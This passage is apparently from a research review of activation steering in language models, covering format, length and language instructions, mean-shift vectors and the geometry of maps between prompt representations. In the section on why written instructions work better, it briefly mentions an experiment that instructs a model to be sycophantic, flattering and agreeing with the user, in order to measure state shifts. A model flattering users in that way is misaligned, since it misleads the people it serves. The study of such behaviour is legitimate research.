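To test whether the average shift changes what the models write, Stolfo's group removed the instructions from 163 test prompts and steered the models with the shift instead. Without steering, about 10% of answers satisfied the missing instruction by accident, for instance by containing no comma. With steering, the rate rose to about 30%. With the written instruction and no steering, it was between 60% and 90%. Mistral 7B gained less than the other models. *Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) lists its published score as 14% with steering and 7% without.

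The averages combine instructions for which steering worked well with instructions for which there was no steering. Stolfo's group chose the layer for each format instruction by trying several layers on eight held-out prompts, and they rejected any layer that made the answers repetitive. If no layer helped, they did not steer the model for that instruction. They steered for seven of the 12 format instructions in Phi-3, Gemma 2 2B and Mistral, and for eight in Gemma 2 9B.

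Three instructions got no vector in any of the models: the closing sentence, the three set replies, and a request for a given number of sections. Each calls for different outputs on different prompts, which one average shift can't specify. The instruction to add a title is more puzzling, because its shifts clustered well but steering helped in only one of the four models and sometimes produced strings of angle brackets. Apparently, shifts can resemble one another even when their average is not a usable substitute for the instruction.

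Letter case gave the best results. In Phi-3 and Gemma 2 2B, the lowercase and capitals vectors alone produced more correct answers than the written instructions did. Xie (2025) repeated the method on Gemma 2 9B in *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference*, with roughly 80 to 90 test prompts per instruction. The lowercase vector succeeded on 95.6% of prompts and the written instruction on 80.0%. The capitals vector succeeded on 65.5% and the written instruction on 70.1%, a difference of about four prompts.

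Xie's JSON vector scored 97.6%, although every answer began with "fastjson", the name of a software library. Stolfo's group had found no layer at which a JSON vector helped the same model. A failure to steer can therefore come from the choice of layer and strength, so it is weak evidence that the shifts differ between prompts.

Stolfo and colleagues checked the content of the answers by having GPT-4o write up to five yes-or-no questions for each base prompt and apply them to the response. Steering without the written instruction lowered the score slightly more than adding the written instruction did. Some answers contained errors, and one steered reply listed Kentucky, Missouri and Mississippi among the thirteen colonies. Most answers stayed on topic, though attention to the base prompt could explain this.

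### Output languages

Steering success varied more for languages than for formats. When the prompt contained no written instruction, Stolfo's group found a useful steering layer for 17 of the 19 languages in Gemma 2 9B, 13 in Phi-3, nine in Gemma 2 2B and seven in Mistral. German, Italian, Portuguese and Russian worked in all four models, while Gujarati and Punjabi worked in none. A likely reason is that small models write some of these languages badly, and a vector can't bring out an ability the model lacks, even if the shift is consistent across prompts.

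The promoted tokens also differ by language. The German vector made German words such as "die" and "im" more likely. The Urdu vector promoted the English words "Islam" and "Pakistan", and the Hindi vector promoted the English words "Indian" and "India". At these layers, the average shifts for Urdu and Hindi seem to carry associations with the language. Later layers may convert these associations into output in that language, and steering for both languages did help in Phi-3.

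Xie's study gives a rough idea of what the language instructions have in common. Xie used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each internal vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. For each of ten output languages, Xie listed the five most active directions in the last-token state, with and without the instruction. Adding the instruction brought one direction into the top five for all ten languages. Other directions entered for a single language or for a pair such as Hindi and Bengali.

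The shift for "answer in German" probably has one part that every language instruction produces and another specific to German. High cosine similarity between the German shifts of different prompts could come mostly from the common part. To measure the German part alone, a researcher could compare against the request with "answer in Hindi" added, instead of the bare request. Vectors computed from translated texts also avoid the common part, because those texts contain no instruction.

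### Why the written instruction works better

The gap between 30% and 60–90% could exist even if the shift is shared, because the two conditions differ in other ways. The model can attend to a written instruction at every layer throughout its answer, whereas steering changes one layer. The average shift also includes prompts on which the model would have disobeyed the instruction. To find which differences matter, Heyman and Vandeputte used the same four models, 12 format instructions and the 14 languages that had both training and test prompts.

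Their method trains a steering vector z for each instruction, together with a rule for its strength at each token of the answer:

λ(h) = max(0, w·h + a),

where w and a are also trained. The steered vector is h + λ(h)z. They trained this model in two ways. One version makes the steered states match the states that the written instruction produces. The other makes the model more likely to give the answers that the written instruction produces, whatever happens to the states in between. The table gives the percentage of answers that followed the instruction, for methods that intervene at a single layer.

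| Condition | Phi-3 Mini | Gemma 2 2B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base prompt only | 11.9 | 10.6 | 6.8 | 11.4 |
| Stolfo and colleagues' method, rerun | 29.0 | 39.1 | 19.8 | 30.8 |
| Fixed strength, trained on answers | 11.6 | 10.7 | 19.0 | 13.4 |
| Varying strength, trained on states | 29.3 | 39.0 | 22.3 | 47.5 |
| Varying strength, trained on answers | 62.8 | 54.9 | 62.7 | 66.1 |
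| Written instruction | 72.5 | 66.8 | 61.8 | 85.7 |

A single direction at a single layer can thus produce most of the written instruction's effect, provided that its strength varies from token to token. The version trained on answers closes about three quarters of the gap between the base prompt and the written instruction in Gemma 2 9B, and all of it in Mistral. But this direction differs from the one along which the written instruction moves the states. Training on states is meant to find that second direction, and it gave much lower scores. For several instructions, Heyman and Vandeputte found that this training hardly reduced the mismatch between the steered and the instructed states. They conclude that movement along one direction can't capture what the model does with those instructions.

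This is the most direct evidence against the translation version for instructions of this kind, but it has two limits. First, five of the instruction types take an argument, such as the number of sections, so they are not fixed transformations. Second, the states belong to the tokens of the answer, whereas the claim usually concerns the last token of the prompt. A shift could be the same for every prompt at that position and still vary along the answer.

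The strength rule resembles the switches that the affine version of the claim excludes. Where w·h + a is positive, the steered vector is

h + (w·h + a)z = (I + zwᵀ)h + az,

which is affine. Everywhere else the rule leaves h unchanged. In Llama 3.2 3B, Heyman and Vandeputte measured how far a written instruction to be sycophantic (to flatter the user and agree) moves the states along the answer. It moved them a long way at sentence boundaries and at points where the answer could turn either way, and hardly at all at many other tokens. A fixed push at every token is bound to be too strong in some places. *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* (2026) likewise blames fixed settings for answers that overdo the instruction, and adjusts the strength at each step.

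Steering has a different limitation with instructions to avoid a word. Stolfo's group computed vectors for requests such as "ensure the word fish does not appear in the answer", and found that adding one often made the forbidden word more likely. The vector for avoiding "fish" promoted "fish", "Fish" and "marine". The last-token state evidently encoded which word the instruction was about, but the average shift didn't carry the "not" in a form that steering could use. An instruction can therefore produce a clear common shift and still depend on later computation for its meaning. The group got better results by computing a vector for including the word and subtracting it.

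Steering also helped when the prompt included the written instruction, noticeably in two of the four models. Since c then averages zero at the last input token, the improvement probably comes from prompts where the instruction had only weakly changed the representation, or from steering at later tokens. Stolfo and colleagues steer at every position because earlier work had found that models follow instructions less closely as they write.

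### Length

For length, Stolfo's group appended phrases such as "Be concise" to 50 base prompts and averaged the shifts at layer 12 of Phi-3. They then steered with a strength c that they set by hand and kept the same for every prompt and token, so this intervention is a true translation. One test prompt asks for a movie plot involving a dream, a fist fight and a superpower. The length of Phi-3's answer fell as c rose:

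| Strength c | Words | Sentences |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 324 | 15 |
| 5 | 228 | 9 |
| 10 | 203 | 10 |
| 20 | 81 | 3 |
| 40 | 23 | 1 |

Answers to 50 other base prompts also became shorter as c increased, and a vector computed from requests for long answers made them longer. Another test used 200 prompts that each stated a limit of one to five sentences. Adding the conciseness vector at c = 20 made Phi-3 keep to the limit more often for all five limits. The group also computed a vector for each exact count, such as "answer using 4 sentences", and these vectors significantly improved compliance for four of the five counts.

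In a t-SNE plot, the shifts for length instructions formed a rough line, with requests for brevity at one end and requests for more than two sentences towards the other. This fits the idea that different length instructions move the model's state along a single direction by different amounts.

The steering results show that a single direction controls length over a wide range, but they do not show that "be concise" moves every prompt equally far along it. A request for a date might hardly move, because its answer is already short. One could test this by plotting each prompt's shift along u against the length of its unsteered answer. A flat line would suggest a translation, a sloping line an affine map, and a line with a kink a threshold.

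### Two instructions at once, and transfer to base models

Stolfo's group also steered Phi-3 toward two instructions at once, pairing format with length in one test and lowercase with a forbidden word in another. In both tests, the model followed both instructions more often. The group added the two vectors at different layers because earlier researchers had mostly failed when they merged several vectors into one. The second vector therefore acts on states that the first has already changed, so these results don't show that the two shifts simply add.

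In another experiment, they added vectors from the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B to the base versions, which are the same models before training on instructions. This made the base models follow format instructions better, whether or not the prompt included the instruction. In the 2B model, the chat model's vectors worked better than vectors computed from the base model itself. A conciseness vector from the 9B chat model also shortened the base model's answers.

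The prompts for the base models end in "A:", while those for the chat models end in the chat marker, so the directions keep some of their effect away from the token where the group measured them. The transfer relies on the two versions using nearly the same coordinates, which is plausible because one is a further-trained copy of the other. Two models trained separately could represent the same instruction along unrelated directions, and for such models Stolfo and colleagues suggest learning a map between the models' representation spaces.

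### Rewording the instruction, and the case of markdown

*SAIF* (2025), which studies instruction following with sparse autoencoders, reports that a mean-difference vector hardly works when the wording of an instruction varies. It therefore uses six wordings of each instruction and keeps the directions that respond consistently across them. Stolfo's format vectors may have been less affected because they were already averaged over many wordings.

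Heyman and Vandeputte's sycophancy experiment also suggests that wording matters. From layer 10 onwards, replacing an instruction with an equivalent one changed the model's states more than replacing it with steering at every layer, the researchers' best imitation of the instruction. Part of any measured shift therefore comes from the instruction's wording, and a collection that repeats one wording will make the shifts look more alike than the meaning alone would.

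How well a vector steers also depends on where it is measured. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) keeps the steering method fixed across three chat models and four families of tasks, changes only the text and tokens from which the vector comes, and finds that success varies substantially. The best vectors came from states in which the model was about to produce or continue the desired behaviour. Other states worked less well, even though they came from text that already displayed it. The model is about to produce its response at the last input token, so this result supports the decision by Stolfo's group to measure there. Poor steering from vectors averaged over a whole text would therefore be weak evidence against a shared shift at the last token.

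The available results on markdown cover only individual elements of it. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) reports that bullet points, formal tone and capitals for emphasis are among the ten most steerable style traits in both a Llama and a Qwen model, while rhyme and screenplay form are among the ten least steerable in both. Stolfo also has vectors for two markdown elements, bullet lists and highlighting with asterisks.

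"Use markdown" is less definite than any of these instructions because it doesn't specify which formatting to use. The model would probably use bullet points for a list of facts about Messi, headings for an essay on Van Buren, and perhaps no markdown for a poem. If the last-token state already reflects this choice of formatting, the shifts will differ by type of request, even though each kind of formatting has its own consistent direction. That would be evidence against a translation, but not necessarily against an affine map.

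Stolfo's pairs would be enough to score a translation (adding one fixed vector) on held-out prompts for each of the 12 format instructions. They are too few to test a general affine map fairly, since Phi-3 Mini's vectors have 3,072 entries.

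## Changing the language of the text

One can translate the request itself instead of adding "answer in French" to it. The base text is then the original sentence, and the transformed text is its translation.

In 2023, researchers were looking for an English-to-French vector in GPT-2. One team tried the difference between "Je m'appelle" and "My name is" in GPT-2 XL and gave up after about an hour. Another experimenter took three Wikipedia sentences with French translations and spliced them at phrase boundaries, so that each new sentence began in English and ended in French. Adding the differences between the spliced and the English sentences made GPT-2 small drift into French-looking text, and the method also worked at layer 20 of GPT-2 XL. But neither model could write coherent French to begin with, and the added vectors were so large that they probably drowned out most of the original content.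 Adding a vector could evidently trigger the switch to French, but nobody could tell whether the text stayed on topic.

### Computing a language vector

Sterz, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *ReCoVeR the Target Language*, worked on language confusion, in which a model answers in a language that the user did not ask for. They start from FLORES-200, a collection of the same sentences in 200 languages. For each language l and each layer, they average the hidden states over all tokens of a sentence and then over all n sentences:

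v(l) = (1/n) Σ h̄(s, l),

where h̄(s, l) is the token average for sentence s in language l. They leave out the start marker at the beginning of each sentence. The average over languages,

c = (1/|L|) Σ v(l),

estimates what the sentences have in common whatever the language, and the language vector is the remainder,

r(l) = v(l) − c.

To get a French answer to an English prompt, Sterz and colleagues add a multiple of r(French) − r(English). The shared term c cancels, leaving v(French) − v(English), which equals the mean shift over all the sentence pairs. Like any mean shift, it doesn't depend on how the sentences are paired. The parallel corpus still matters because it gives both languages the same topics. If the French texts were recipes and the English ones news reports, the difference would include the change of topic as well as the change of language.

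Sterz and colleagues divide the difference by its length and multiply it by a strength α, which they tune for each model. They add the result at every layer and at every token except the first. For Gemma 2, the map at each layer only adds a constant vector. For Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, they also scale each steered vector back to its original length, which makes the map slightly nonlinear.

### The assumption that content and language add

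The recipe assumes that

h̄(s, l) = a(s) + b(l),

where a(s) depends only on the content and b(l) only on the language. Every sentence then has the same English-to-French shift, b(French) − b(English), so the assumption is the translation version of the claim in another form. If it is false, the formula needs a third term, e(s, l), for whatever is specific to this sentence in this language. One can define e so that it averages to zero over sentences and over languages. It then vanishes from every v(l), and the recipe gives the same language vectors whether e is tiny or huge.

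Suppose two sentences have the English vectors (0, 0) and (4, 0), and the French vectors (1, 2) and (5, −2). The shifts from English to French are (1, 2) and (1, −2). Their cosine is −0.6, and adding the same vector to both English vectors explains at most 20% of the shifts' total squared length. The recipe still returns a French-minus-English vector of (1, 0), which doesn't show that the two sentences moved mostly in opposite directions.

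There are several reasons to expect a sizeable e. A sentence full of names and numbers changes less in translation than one made of ordinary words, so its shift should be shorter. A model that knows little Swahili may separate topics less well in Swahili than in English. Its representations of different topics would then be closer together in Swahili, which an affine map can describe but adding a fixed vector can't. French and English use different tokens, so their average vectors differ before the first layer, even in an untrained network. In early layers, a language vector may reflect little more than which tokens the text contains.

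### What steering with language vectors achieves

Sterz and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 2B. On a benchmark of English prompts that specify another language for the answer, steering raised the share of lines in the right language from 91.0% to 97.9% in Llama, from 92.3% to 95.2% in Qwen and from 81.8% to 94.5% in Gemma.

The effect was much larger on MultiQ, a set of short questions, where both the question and the instruction were in languages such as German, Basque or Chinese. Without steering, Llama and Gemma mostly failed to use the requested language, and Qwen failed in about four lines out of ten. They tended to answer in the language of the question instead. The table gives the percentage of lines in the requested language and of answers that were both correct and in that language.

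| Model | Language, unsteered | Language, steered | Language, trained map | Correct, unsteered | Correct, steered | Correct, trained map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33.1 | 93.7 | 91.4 | 16.6 | 25.4 | 40.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 58.0 | 88.1 | 90.9 | 27.8 | 32.1 | 32.3 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 35.7 | 76.1 | 83.0 | 17.9 | 27.4 | 29.4 |

Steering raised the number of correct answers in all three models, but by less than it raised the number of answers in the right language. Dividing the first number by the second roughly estimates how often an answer in the right language was also correct. With steering, this share fell from about 50% in all three models to 27% for Llama and 36% for the other two. Part of the fall may come from selection, since the unsteered models may have switched language mainly on easy questions or into languages they handle well, but part of it is probably because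 steering damaged the content of the answers.

The "trained map" columns bear on the choice between a translation and an affine map. Sterz and colleagues added a correction that depends on h, using a low-rank matrix trained on 4,400 prompt-answer pairs. For a given pair of languages, the result is an affine map, apart from the rescaling of lengths. With this map, the models answered in the right language about as often as with the plain vector. Llama also gave many more correct answers, which fits the idea that a translation is enough to change the language but disturbs the content. However, the gain was small in the other two models, and the training may have improved Llama's question answering in ways unrelated to geometry.

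When the prompt was already in the intended language, steering did little harm. Qwen's accuracy on MultiQ rose from 61.8% to 62.7%, Gemma's fell from 38.5% to 38.3%, and Llama's fell from 64.4% to 61.3%. Llama's scores on a translated multiple-choice exam changed by at most 0.4 points, but the model only had to name an option, so the exam barely tests whether it can still write fluent answers.

Steering can strongly affect the language of Llama's summaries. When asked to summarise Spanish articles in French, the model never wrote in French without steering and always did with it. Over four language pairs, the overlap between the steered model's summaries and the reference summaries stayed about the same or rose slightly.

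The shift depends on the starting language as well as the target. An earlier method computes one vector per target language to counter the model's tendency to fall back on English. On the non-English MultiQ prompts, it left Llama's score almost unchanged, at 33.4%. The additive picture predicts this, because the shift from French to German is b(German) − b(French), and a vector that removes the English component leaves the French one in place.

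These experiments show that the mean shift has a causal effect in three models. Sterz and colleagues do not report how closely the shifts of individual sentences match that mean, or how much of those shifts the mean explains.

### Language in a few coordinates or along one axis

A French-minus-English vector in Llama 2 7B has 4,096 entries, and *Language Lives in Sparse Dimensions* (2025) argues that only a small fraction of them matter. The study computes the mean final-layer vector for 50 English sentences and for their translations, and keeps the 400 entries in which the two means differ most. A second version, which needs no English text, compares the target language's mean in a middle layer with its mean in the final layer, on the theory that the middle layers hold an English-like version of the text.

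To steer the model toward a target language, the researchers pick one layer and overwrite these 400 entries with that language's mean values, scaled by a constant, leaving the other entries unchanged. This map is affine but not a translation, because it sets the 400 entries to the same values for every prompt, erasing any information they held about the topic.

They tested the intervention on prompts that ask for a translation "into a target language" without naming one. These prompts already tell the model to translate, so the intervention only had to set the language. The second version of the intervention produced the intended language in 91.1% of cases with Llama 2 7B, 96.9% with Llama 2 13B and 93.9% with Llama 3.1 8B, but only 55.6% with Aya 23 8B, a model with more multilingual training.

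Steering worked less well for question answering. On questions about an English passage, the 7B model's F1 score (a measure of word overlap with the correct answer) was 51.1 in English without intervention and 20.5 when the researchers steered it into other languages. This comparison exaggerates the drop caused by steering, because the model can copy English answers from the passage but can't copy answers in other languages.

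The claim that the difference lies in "a few dimensions" also depends on the choice of axes. Rotating all the vectors would spread the same difference over every coordinate without changing any length or angle. A weaker finding holds after any rotation, namely that a map that alters only a 400-dimensional subspace can change the output language. The number 400 is a compromise, since altering fewer entries gave better translations but produced the intended language less often.

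In *Language steering in latent space to mitigate unintended code-switching*, Goncharov, Kondusov and Zaytsev (2025) studied how two small models (Qwen 2.5 1.5B and Llama 3.2 1B) represent 50 sentences in English, Spanish, Russian, Chinese and Hindi. They applied principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, to these representations. In the final layer, position along this one direction was enough to tell English from each of the other languages with 96–100% accuracy. The languages formed loose clusters in early layers and sharp ones near the end.

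As with any successful probe, the shifts themselves could still be very uneven. The steering rule of Goncharov and colleagues is more informative. If v is the axis, with length 1, and m is the mean of all the vectors, then

h → h + s[(h − m)·v]v.

The rule multiplies each vector's component along the axis, measured from the mean, by 1 + s. Setting s to −1 removes the component, and setting it to −2 reverses its sign. The best values for returning mixed text to English mostly lay between −2.2 and −5, so the rule moved Spanish or Russian tokens well over to the English side. It treats every token alike, so it would also move an English token to the non-English side. That may be one reason small changes in s turned fluent text into repetition.

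Steering the last two layers of the Llama model reduced language mixing when the model continued English text that switched to another language halfway. The measure of mixing fell from 0.62 to 0.11 for Spanish and from 0.59 to 0.01 for Russian. Goncharov and colleagues steered only towards English and didn't check whether steering preserved the meaning. For Hindi in the Qwen model, the best s was +5, while all the others were negative, so the main axis of variation there probably wasn't language.

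### Language families and the choice of layer

Similar languages tend to have similar language vectors. When Sterz and colleagues clustered their vectors at the last layer, French, Spanish, Italian and Portuguese grouped together in all three models, with Spanish and Portuguese closest. Script also seems to matter. In Llama, Japanese was near Chinese, which belongs to another language family but shares many characters with it. In Qwen, Chinese instead grouped with Hindi, Bengali and Tamil, which are also spoken in Asia but otherwise have little in common with it.

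The vectors r(l) sum to zero by construction, so their average pairwise cosine must be slightly negative if they have equal lengths. A high cosine between Spanish and Portuguese therefore does not come from a component that all languages share. It does depend on which languages are included in the average c, because adding more Romance languages would move c towards them and make the Romance vectors look less alike.

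The overlap of coordinates in *Language Lives in Sparse Dimensions* follows a similar pattern. Of the 400 coordinates chosen for each language in Llama 2 7B, Chinese and Japanese share 193, French and Spanish 152, and French and Japanese 88. Two random choices of 400 coordinates out of 4,096 would share about 39, so even French and Japanese, which are unrelated, share more than twice as many as chance predicts. Some of the shared coordinates may change a great deal between the middle and final layers for text in any language, including English.

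*Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) finds the same language families in sparse features. Its researchers trained sparse autoencoders for Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B on 21 languages. They computed each language's vector by subtracting the average code of the other languages from its own average code. In layer 23 of Gemma, vectors within the Romance or the Germanic family correlated strongly, and vectors from different families correlated less strongly.

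The study also proposes a rule for choosing a layer before any steering. It uses the correlations between the language vectors at each layer to compute f, the fraction of the variation that lies along their main common axis. A high f means that the languages are strongly aligned, and 1 − f measures how distinct they remain. The rule picks the layers where f is about one half, which are layers 14 and 23 in Gemma and layers 13 to 15 in Llama. Steering into a language other than the prompt's worked best at or near these layers. The researchers acknowledge that the threshold of one half has no deeper justification, and they tested it on only two models.

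Put side by side, the four studies recommend quite different depths.

| Study | Effect on the representation | Layers |
|---|---|---|
| Sterz and colleagues | adds a fixed vector, in some models followed by rescaling | all |
| *Language Lives in Sparse Dimensions* | overwrites 400 entries | one, between 19 and 29 |
| Goncharov and colleagues | multiplies the component along one axis | the last two |
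| *Multilingual Steering by Design* | adds a fixed vector to the sparse code | 13–15 in Llama, 14 or 23 in Gemma |

The disagreement comes partly from the tasks. Goncharov and colleagues wanted to suppress stray foreign words, and a correction in a late layer is enough for that. Writing a whole answer in another language takes more computation after the switch, and *Language Lives in Sparse Dimensions* got better translations by intervening in earlier layers. The layer where language is easiest to read from the vectors is therefore not necessarily the best place to change it. When Sterz and colleagues left out one layer at a time from their intervention in Qwen, performance fell most when the missing layer was one of the first two or one of layers 22 to 27, and less when it was in between.

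### English-leaning middle layers

That pattern fits a common picture of multilingual models, in which the early layers process the input language, the middle layers represent content in a form partly shared across languages, and the late layers produce the output language. Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, examined this picture in four larger models using the logit lens, which applies the model's output matrix to a middle-layer vector to find the closest word. When Llama 3.1 70B wrote a French sentence about a boat on a calm lake, the closest words in its middle layers included "water", "lake" and "sun" before the French nouns appeared. Small grammatical words such as "du" mostly weren't preceded by English words in this way.

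The proportion of words with such an English stage varied by model. For Mandarin, it was 41% in Aya 23 35B and 71% in Gemma 2 27B, so a word does not have to pass through English. Even the words that do pass near English may not be represented in English in any strong sense. Chris Wendler and colleagues argued in 2024 that the middle layers hold language-neutral concepts that happen to lie closer to English output words.

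To decide between these views, Schut and colleagues steered the models towards a topic and an output language at the same time. They computed the topic vectors from sentences in five languages, using 72 target words such as "animal". For Dutch output, they would add a Dutch language vector and a topic vector from, say, English or Dutch sentences. The English topic vectors generally worked best, even for output in other languages. They reason that the source language shouldn't matter if the space is language-neutral. But the English vectors may simply be less noisy, since Llama's tokeniser splits the English words in their list into 1.39 tokens on average and the French words into 2.03.

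The same topic vectors also test whether content and language add. Under additivity, the vector for "love" minus "hate" in language l would be

[a(love) + b(l)] − [a(hate) + b(l)] = a(love) − a(hate),

and would be identical in every language. Schut and colleagues found cosines of about 0.8 between topic vectors from different languages. This is high for vectors with thousands of entries, and it leaves room for a real interaction between topic and language. It also understates the agreement, because each vector came from only a handful of sentences and the sentences were not translations of one another.

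Schut and colleagues also took the vectors for "the capital of Canada" in English and in Dutch, mixed them in varying proportions, and let the model continue from the mixture. Accuracy stayed roughly between the levels for the two languages, while the language of the answer changed. They take this as a sign that the fact and its language are separable. The result is only weak evidence for a shift shared across prompts, because each mixture uses the Dutch vector for the same fact. A stricter test would add the average English-to-Dutch difference for other countries to the English vector for Canada.

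The choice of layer mattered here too. On average, steering worked at only 20–40% of the layers tested, and English topic vectors were the least sensitive to the choice. Steering counted as successful if the target word appeared and the text didn't collapse into stuttering. The figure therefore describes how easily a topic can be steered across languages, not the proportion of layers where a language shift works.

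### Reading French and being told to answer in French

Translating the Messi prompt from English into French shifts the model's representation, and so does adding "answer in French" to the English version. No study appears to have measured the angle between these two shifts on the same prompts, so the evidence for how they compare is indirect.

The steering results suggest that changing the language of a text and instructing the model to answer in that language cause substantially overlapping shifts. Sterz and colleagues computed their vectors from plain sentences that contain no instruction. They then removed the instruction from the test prompts and steered with the vectors alone. In Llama and Gemma, this set the answer language more reliably than the written instruction did. In Qwen and Gemma, the best steering strength was twice what it had been with the instruction present, which is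 expected if the instruction normally produces part of the same shift.

This success has a fairly mundane explanation. A language model predicts the next token at every position, so in the middle of a French sentence it has just read French and is about to produce more. Averaging over all positions combines the representations of French input and French output. Because a vector from French text already partly represents output, its ability to change the output doesn't show that the model represents reading and writing a language in the same way.

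The last-token state has a similar problem, because people usually get an answer in the language they write in. *OLA* (2026) found that when a prompt mixed English and Korean without saying which to answer in, models answered in Korean more often the more Korean characters it contained. They also tended to answer in the language of the final word, whatever its grammatical role. A request written in French therefore acts as an implicit instruction to answer in French, and for that reason alone, the shift it produces at the last token should overlap with the shift produced by an explicit instruction.

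Adding "answer in French" to an English request is unlikely to cause the same shift as writing the request in French. Part of the instruction's shift seems to come with any language instruction, as Xie's sparse features suggested, and a plain French request lacks that part. The French request also carries traces of French wording that the English one does not. The MultiQ results show that an instruction and the language of the prompt can also conflict. When a French question came with a French instruction to answer in German, Llama tended to answer in French. Its compliance was 33% on these prompts and 91% on English ones. The questions also differed, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that the effect of an instruction depends on the language of the prompt.

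A clean comparison needs prompts in which the input and output languages vary independently. *When Meanings Meet* (2026) uses such prompts for single words, with a label for each language, so that Spanish to English and Spanish to French differ only in the output. For whole requests, let h(i, o) be the last-token state for a request in language i with an explicit instruction to answer in language o. The reading shift is then

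h(French, English) − h(English, English),

and the output shift is

h(English, French) − h(English, English).

All three states come from prompts with an instruction, so the part that every language instruction shares cancels out. The cosine between the two shifts would measure how much they have in common. If the instruction were always in English, the reading shift would not include a translation of the instruction.

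Inserting the vectors into a running model would show which of them the later layers use. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) has a suitable procedure for translation prompts, which replaces the last-token state at one layer with the state from the same item in another condition, or from a different item, and tracks the output language. If the state from a different item switches the language just as well, the part of the state that sets the language doesn't depend on the content. If inserting the reading shift left the output in English but inserting the output shift changed it to French, that would show that the model represents the two separately.

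## Asking a different question about the same text

Cheng and Kriegeskorte kept a text or image fixed and changed the question about it. They measured how flexible a map has to be to turn the model's states under one question into its states under the other, and scored the fitted maps against the true vectors of held-out prompts. The studies of format and language instructions computed average shifts and steered with them, but did not score maps this way.

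One of the researchers' collections contains short stories, such as a joyful one about a performance review and a sad one about a thesis defence. The researchers run the model on each story twice, once with "What topic is this text about?" and once with "What emotion does this text express?", which gives two last-token states per story. They then fit a single map f, for all the stories, from the topic states to the emotion states.

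### Models, texts and questions

The researchers gave the texts to three language models (OPT-2.7B, Llama 3 8B Instruct and Qwen3 8B). They gave pictures and questions about them to three vision-language models (BLIP-2, LLaVA-OneVision 7B and Qwen3-VL 8B). Each of the six collections varies two attributes, so they could ask about either.

| Collection | Items | What varies |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional stories | 1,920 | 8 emotions, 8 topics |
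| Passages in different styles | 1,440 | 6 styles, 4 topics |
| Sentences containing numbers | 1,247 | the numbers and the kind of numerical task |
| Emotional images | 1,600 | 8 emotions, 4 kinds of content |
| Images in artistic styles | 1,920 | 7 styles, 4 scenes |
| Everyday photographs | 1,000 | whether people appear, and how many |

The pairs of questions fall into six groups. An open question asks for the value of an attribute, and a yes/no question asks about one value.

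| Change of question | Example |
|---|---|
| Open to open, other attribute | "What topic is this text about?" to "What emotion does this text express?" |
| Yes/no to yes/no, other attribute | "Is this about a career?" to "Does this text express joy?" |
| Open to yes/no, same attribute | "What emotion does this text express?" to "Does this text express joy?" |
| Yes/no to yes/no, same attribute | "Does this text express joy?" to "Does this text express sadness?" |
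| Irrelevant to open | "What is the capital of France?" to "What emotion does this text express?" |
| Irrelevant to yes/no | "What is the capital of France?" to "Does this text express joy?" |

For the language models, both prompts in a pair end with the same tokens. These are the usual marker for the two chat models and "Answer:" for OPT, which has no instruction training.

### Fitting the five maps

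The researchers fit five maps for each model, layer, collection and pair of questions, and score them by five-fold cross-validation. As before, uᵢ and vᵢ are the two states of story i, each minus its average, here for the topic and emotion questions.

The translation amounts to using uᵢ itself as the prediction of vᵢ.

The rigid map predicts vᵢ as cQuᵢ. To find the rotation or reflection Q, one adds up the matrices uᵢvᵢᵀ over all training stories and factors the sum as UΣVᵀ, where U and V are rotations or reflections and Σ is diagonal. The best Q is VUᵀ, and the best scale is

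c = Σ vᵢ·Quᵢ / Σ|uᵢ|².

The axis-scaled map keeps this Q and gives every entry of the rotated vector its own factor. If zᵢ = Quᵢ, the factor for entry j is

dⱼ = Σ zᵢⱼvᵢⱼ / Σ zᵢⱼ²,

with both sums running over stories. This map can amplify entry 7 and suppress entry 8, but it can't mix them any further.

The affine map removes that restriction by letting each entry of the predicted emotion state depend on every entry of the topic state. Ridge regression sets the weights. The last map is a small neural network with one hidden layer of 512 units, trained for 200 passes over the training items. It can also represent curves and thresholds.

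Cheng and Kriegeskorte report how much more of the change each map explains than the map before it. If the translation explained 70% of the change on held-out stories and the rigid map 75%, the rigid map's contribution would be 5 percentage points. A contribution can be negative, since a looser map can do worse on held-out stories.

### How much each map explains

Translation explained the largest share of the change, dominating in the early layers and remaining substantial in the late ones. The looser maps added less, mainly from the middle layers onwards, and their contributions peaked near the end of the network. On average over models, collections and layers, the affine map added the second-largest share and the rigid map the third. Axis scaling and the neural network added the least. This order was the same in all six groups of question pairs. The paper charts the shares without listing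 values, so they can't be compared precisely with those in other studies.

The early layers are weak evidence for a shared translation, because the last-token state there may contain too little information about the story for the shifts to differ. The middle and late layers are a better test, and in those layers the translation leaves more of the shift for the other maps to account for.

Pairs of yes/no questions needed more rotation, reflection and affine mixing than other pairs, and the change from "joy?" to "sadness?" suggests why. The answer changes from yes to no for a joyful story, changes from no to yes for a sad one, and stays no for an angry one. If the last-token state encodes the coming answer, the states for the joyful and sad stories have to move in roughly opposite directions, which no single vector can describe. When the question changes from topic to emotion, every story needs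 a new kind of answer, and one shift shared by all the stories can encode that change. So the large translation in the other pairs may mostly encode what kind of answer to give.

The individual models didn't all fit this pattern. For yes/no pairs about the same attribute, Llama and Qwen used more rotation, whereas OPT relied more on translation. OPT also relied less on translation in early layers overall. Cheng and Kriegeskorte suggest that Llama and Qwen use a compact "instruction code" and that OPT spreads the effect of a prompt over more dimensions. But OPT is smaller, lacks instruction training and received a different prompt format, so the comparison can't isolate the cause.

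The researchers also counted the dimensions that contribute appreciably to the best rotation, defined as those whose entries in Σ are larger than 1% of the largest. Changing the question from topic to emotion involved more dimensions than the changes of question in the other two text collections, even where rotation explained little. Llama tended to have the lowest counts of the three language models.

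### Why a translation leaves the stories grouped by topic

A model's states for two stories about thesis defences should lie close together when the question is about topic, even if one story is joyful and the other sad. When the question is about emotion, the state for the joyful one should lie closer to that for a joyful story about an airport delay. Cheng and Kriegeskorte found this regrouping across their models and collections. It became stronger with depth, and in the top layers the states clearly reflected the attribute in the question.

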